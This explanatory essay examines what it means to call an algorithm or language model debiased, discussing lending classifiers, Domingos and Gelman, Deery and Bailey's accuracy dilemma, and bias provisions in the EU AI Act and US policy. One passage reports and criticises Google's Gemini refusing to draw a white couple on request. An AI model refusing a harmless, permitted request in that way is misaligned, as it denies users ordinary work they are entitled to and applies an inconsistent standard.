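A classifier can meet a standard for being debiased at one threshold and fail it at another. Suppose a bank's classifier gives 20% of each group a default-risk score of 0.6. Everyone else in group A scores 0.1. In group B, another 30% score 0.4 and the remaining half score 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank flags 20% of both groups. If it lowers the threshold to 0.3 because missed defaulters have become more expensive, it flags 20% of group A and 50% of group B. The scores haven't changed, but the classifier no longer meets a standard of equal flagging rates. A definition that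 uses error rates would also require the bank to say which label it counts as a default.

A claim like this is coherent and testable, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. The earlier adjustment, which randomised some decisions in group A, made the loan classifier satisfy equalised odds but violate predictive parity.

### Making the effects less unjust

In *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), the sociologist Mike Zajko doubts that removing bias is the right goal and argues that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. If predatory lenders targeted every group equally, a comparison between groups would reveal no problem. Equal treatment when a decision is made also leaves earlier disadvantages in place. A bank that applies the same credit rules to everyone does nothing about the lower wages that make those rules harder for members of group B to meet. Zajko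 thinks it is more useful to say what kind of society one wants than to speak of bias as something to subtract.

One can still call a classifier debiased in the sense that its effects are less unjust than before. This claim is about both the classifier and how it is used. If the bank offered flagged applicants smaller loans instead of refusing them, the effects could improve without any change to the scores.

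The claim also needs to specify what the classifier is being compared with. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, state that algorithms trained on biased data will increase inequality unless someone intervenes. That is too strong as a general rule. If a classifier replaces a loan officer and reproduces half of the officer's prejudice, inequality may fall, although a better classifier would reduce it further. The same classifier would still be unjust compared with a policy of lending to everyone who can repay.

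### "Only differently biased"

Retraining never produces a learner without inductive bias, but it can still produce a better one. A sceptic who says that a debiased classifier is only differently biased has therefore not shown that debiasing is no improvement. Similarly, a kitchen scale that reads 2 grams heavy is better than one that reads 20 grams heavy, although both are wrong.

The objection also confuses two senses of "bias". When Obermeyer and colleagues gave the health program a new label to predict, they reduced the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score. The program still needed an inductive bias to make predictions, but that bias did not replace the one they had reduced.

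"Differently biased" is a fair description of some changes, though. Clearing a quarter of group B's flags at random, one of the options considered earlier, gets loans for 40 more reliable applicants but also for 60 more who will default. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each result matters.

A related worry, raised in *Is there a silver lining to algorithm bias* (Blog of the APA, 2024), is that correcting for bias will always be one-sided because ideas of bias vary between communities. Its example is Google's Gemini, which, according to The Spectator Australia, drew Black or Asian couples on request but refused to draw a white couple. Its stated reason was to avoid harmful stereotypes. Google's earlier image search had the opposite bias, for instance treating doctors and lawyers as white.

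The Gemini case shows that a correction can go wrong, but it also counts against the view that all corrections are equally one-sided. Critics could call the refusals a mistake because better corrections were possible. For example, a program that drew any couple on request, and varied people's race when the request didn't specify it, would avoid the refusals without going back to the old assumption.

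### Does debiasing mean adding bias?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made a stronger claim in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020): "'Debiasing', in other words, means adding bias." He argued that learning algorithms are complex formulas that know nothing about race or gender and can't be sexist any more than y = ax + b can. In his view, correcting them means inserting biases in favour of particular groups, which makes the algorithms perform worse. For example, a credit program might reject better-qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of women and men, and a parole program might release more dangerous prisoners to keep racial proportions equal.

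Domingos concedes that data can be biased. The statistician Andrew Gelman based a reply on this point in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*. If x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too, and subtracting the bias from x can correct the result. Suppose a credit agency overstates the debt of each person in group B by £1,000, and the bank's score rises by 0.01 for every £100 of debt. Group B's scores are then 0.1 too high. Subtracting £1,000 from each of their recorded debts removes the error without favouring anybody.

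Gelman thinks Domingos is half right, because the size of a bias is usually unknown and a correction can increase it. If the bias is b and the bank subtracts c, the remaining bias is b − c. This is smaller in size than b only if c has the same sign as b and is less than twice as large. Subtracting £500 or £1,500 would halve the £1,000 error in group B's debts, while subtracting £3,000 would double it in the other direction.

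Domingos's claim that debiasing adds bias is true in some cases. If scores of 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B are accurate, giving everyone 0.3 adds an error to every score. But if the 0.4 comes from the clerks' mistakes described earlier, lowering group B's scores to 0.2 removes an error. Because the formula and the original scores are the same in both cases, one can tell whether debiasing adds bias only by finding out how the records were made.

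Bridewell and colleagues criticise Domingos with a deliberately absurd argument. In a 2015 book, Domingos suggested that the human brain runs a "master algorithm" for learning. If people are algorithms and algorithms can't be biased, then people can't be biased. Yet the Spectator article opens by contrasting algorithms with humans and "all their biases". Domingos could avoid this contradiction by saying that people are more than algorithms, but Bridewell and colleagues suggest the less drastic claim that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it is trained on any data. That may be true of the bank's training program, but not of a loan classifier trained on the records of a particular society.

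Domingos also objects to banning every feature that correlates with race or gender. He argues that such a ban would make machine learning nearly impossible and would remove information needed to keep unwanted influences out of decisions. The postcode example supports the second point, since the postcode became useful to the learner because the group label was deleted. But that point supports debiasing the classifier by other means rather than leaving it alone.

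### When an accurate language model is objectionable

Even a correction that works may remove something worth keeping. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes two ways a language system can be right: descriptive accuracy, which means matching how people actually use language, and normative correctness, which means matching how they ought to use it. People expect a camera to be accurate, not moral. Deery and Bailey imagine one called the iBlur that blurs anything morally objectionable. It would blur a shoplifter's face, so nobody could use the picture to hold the thief accountable.

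They give the four combinations of these properties playful names.

| | Normatively correct | Normatively incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptively accurate | Utopia-land | Dilemma-land |
| Descriptively inaccurate | Fantasy-land | Disaster-land |

In Dilemma-land, a model gives objectionable outputs because it is accurate. For example, a word embedding may complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker" because of how people write about men and women. If developers remove the association, they lose accuracy and may hide evidence of sexism. If they leave it in, the model may spread the association to more readers, whose writing then becomes training data for other models. (Analogy tests can mislead, however. Deery and Bailey cite research showing that some of these programs could not return a word already in the question, so "man is to doctor as woman is to" could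 never produce "doctor".)

Which side of the dilemma matters more depends on the application. If someone says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, a speech recognition program has to transcribe the sentence and a translation program has to translate it, but a chatbot should never give it as its own answer to a question about marriage. Deery and Bailey therefore prefer to control a model's outputs in each application instead of trying to debias the model itself. They compare this to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen without first ridding the judges of their prejudices. The comparison is imperfect because a screen hides information from the judges before they decide, which is more like deleting a feature than correcting an output.

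Some of Deery and Bailey's examples don't involve a dilemma. In one, they used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish, which has no gendered pronouns, and back into English. The second sentence became "She is a nurse." The pronoun reflected a pattern in how people write about nurses, but it was wrong about John's brother. Correcting it would make the translation both less sexist and more accurate.

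Calling a model "accurate" therefore requires specifying what it should match and for which population. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in 2021 that large language models learn from text that underrepresents marginalised people, so the models don't reflect the world as it is. Yoav Goldberg replied that reflecting the language of the training text is at least as valid an aim. A model could accurately reflect the websites it learned from without reflecting the whole population that speaks the language.

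The dilemma is also easier to escape for a model than for a single output, because researchers can study an unaltered model while the public uses a corrected one. It is harder to escape when one output has to serve both purposes. In 2018, women headed 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed more women might weaken a stereotype, but it would also make the inequality harder to see. Deery and Bailey doubt that real search results are accurate enough to raise the dilemma, and they recommend weighing the drawbacks case by case. A search engine could also show varied pictures next to the actual percentage, which would preserve most of the information.

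### An accurate lender in an unjust society

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* opens with a case called Bank Loan. A bank's program lends less often to members of an ethnic minority, B, than to the majority. The difference disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because of injustice in schools, housing and workplaces, and they are less likely to repay. The program is accurate, but using it widens the racial wealth gap.

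No correction of errors would help here, because the case contains none. Whether the program is biased depends on whether its connection to injustice counts. The paper argues that people with power over others should be careful about saying that it does:

1. Calling a program biased in public usually implies that someone must fix it, limit its use or compensate the people it harmed. It therefore makes a moral demand.
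2. People who use power or social pressure to impose a moral demand may do so only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are pushing others around.
3. The leading definitions of bias assume that inequality is bad in itself and that anything that contributes to an unjust situation is wrong.
4. People can reasonably disagree with both assumptions.
5. So lawmakers, ethics committees and activists shouldn't call a program biased on the basis of these definitions.

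The second step rules out fewer demands than it seems to, because the paper counts a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides are rational, reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. It argues that someone who rejects a vaccine mandate in a deadly pandemic has made a mistake or lacks information. The requirement also doesn't apply to a philosophy seminar, or to a chief executive who decides that her company's program is too biased to use.

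To support the fourth step, the paper describes a program that detects a serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff catch 90% of cases. The program catches 97% in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Strict egalitarians object to the new gap. People who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone do not object, because both groups are better off than before. If the program caught only 89% of cases in group M, it would be objectionable under every theory the paper considers, because it would fall below the existing standard of care.

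A second version adds background injustice. Members of M make up at least 20% of diabetics but only 7.3% of referrals to specialists, partly because workplace discrimination pushes them into insecure jobs, where they can't afford time off for screening. The program would raise referrals by about 8% in group M and 11% among everyone else, so M's share would fall to 7.1%. The paper holds that people can reasonably deny that hospitals do anything wrong by using the program, since a diagnostic tool isn't meant to solve workplace discrimination. It makes the same point about Taylor Swift. Her ticket sales may increase inequalities that favour white and conventionally attractive performers, but few people would conclude that she shouldn't sell tickets.

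The paper ends with its own definition, under which a program is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are shirking a responsibility.

Egalitarians can object that this excuses too much. If libertarianism is a reasonable theory, and libertarians accept any inequality that arises without force or fraud, one could hardly ever call a program biased for its unequal effects. The paper answers that libertarians have their own grounds for complaint, because some present wealth comes from slavery and other coercion, and because an employer whose tests don't predict performance is failing its shareholders.

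This answer doesn't help with Bank Loan. If the program is equally accurate for both groups, it doesn't meet the first condition for bias, so it isn't biased, whatever justice requires. That is odd, because the case is meant to show that the verdict depends on justice. The condition also doesn't specify what "less accurate" means. The loan classifier described earlier correctly classifies 84% of group A and 68% of group B, but its flags are equally reliable in both groups.

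An egalitarian can also reject the idea that making no moral demand is the respectful default. In the paper, the least demanding theory prevails when reasonable theories conflict. Zajko argues that attempts to stay neutral are conservative in practice because they preserve existing inequalities. A bank that refuses loans also exercises power, and the people it refuses could reasonably reject its rules. A defender of the paper could reply that a refusal makes no moral demand on the applicant. But then the requirement protects the bank from its critics without protecting the applicants it refuses.

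The first step of the argument is more persuasive. If "biased" usually implies that someone must act, a critic of the bank should say who must do what. The claim that the bank refuses group B more often because employers underpay its members is factual, and people can debate it separately from the demand that the bank therefore offer those members smaller loans.

### Official wording

Official documents differ in how clearly they define the bias they address. In voluntary 2022 guidance for NIST, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that bias is not always negative and that some of it is "purposeful and beneficial", as when shopping sites model their customers' preferences. NIST's *AI Research* page repeats the first point. This rules out removing all bias as a goal but leaves organisations to choose a standard. Article 10 of the EU AI Act is more specific. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers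 of high-risk systems to look for and address biases in their data that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but it sets no numerical limit. The Act is in force, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the high-risk requirements will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into products. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the amendment also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. The US executive order of July 2025 on "preventing woke AI" is the least clear of the three. According to Humphreys's *AI free from bias and ideology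 is a fantasy* (2025), it requires companies that want government business to ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a biased ideology. If "top-down" means imposed by developers, a model could meet this demand while reproducing every stereotype in its training text, and a developer who corrected those stereotypes might violate it. The demand is coherent only if the government specifies which ideologies count and how it will test for them.
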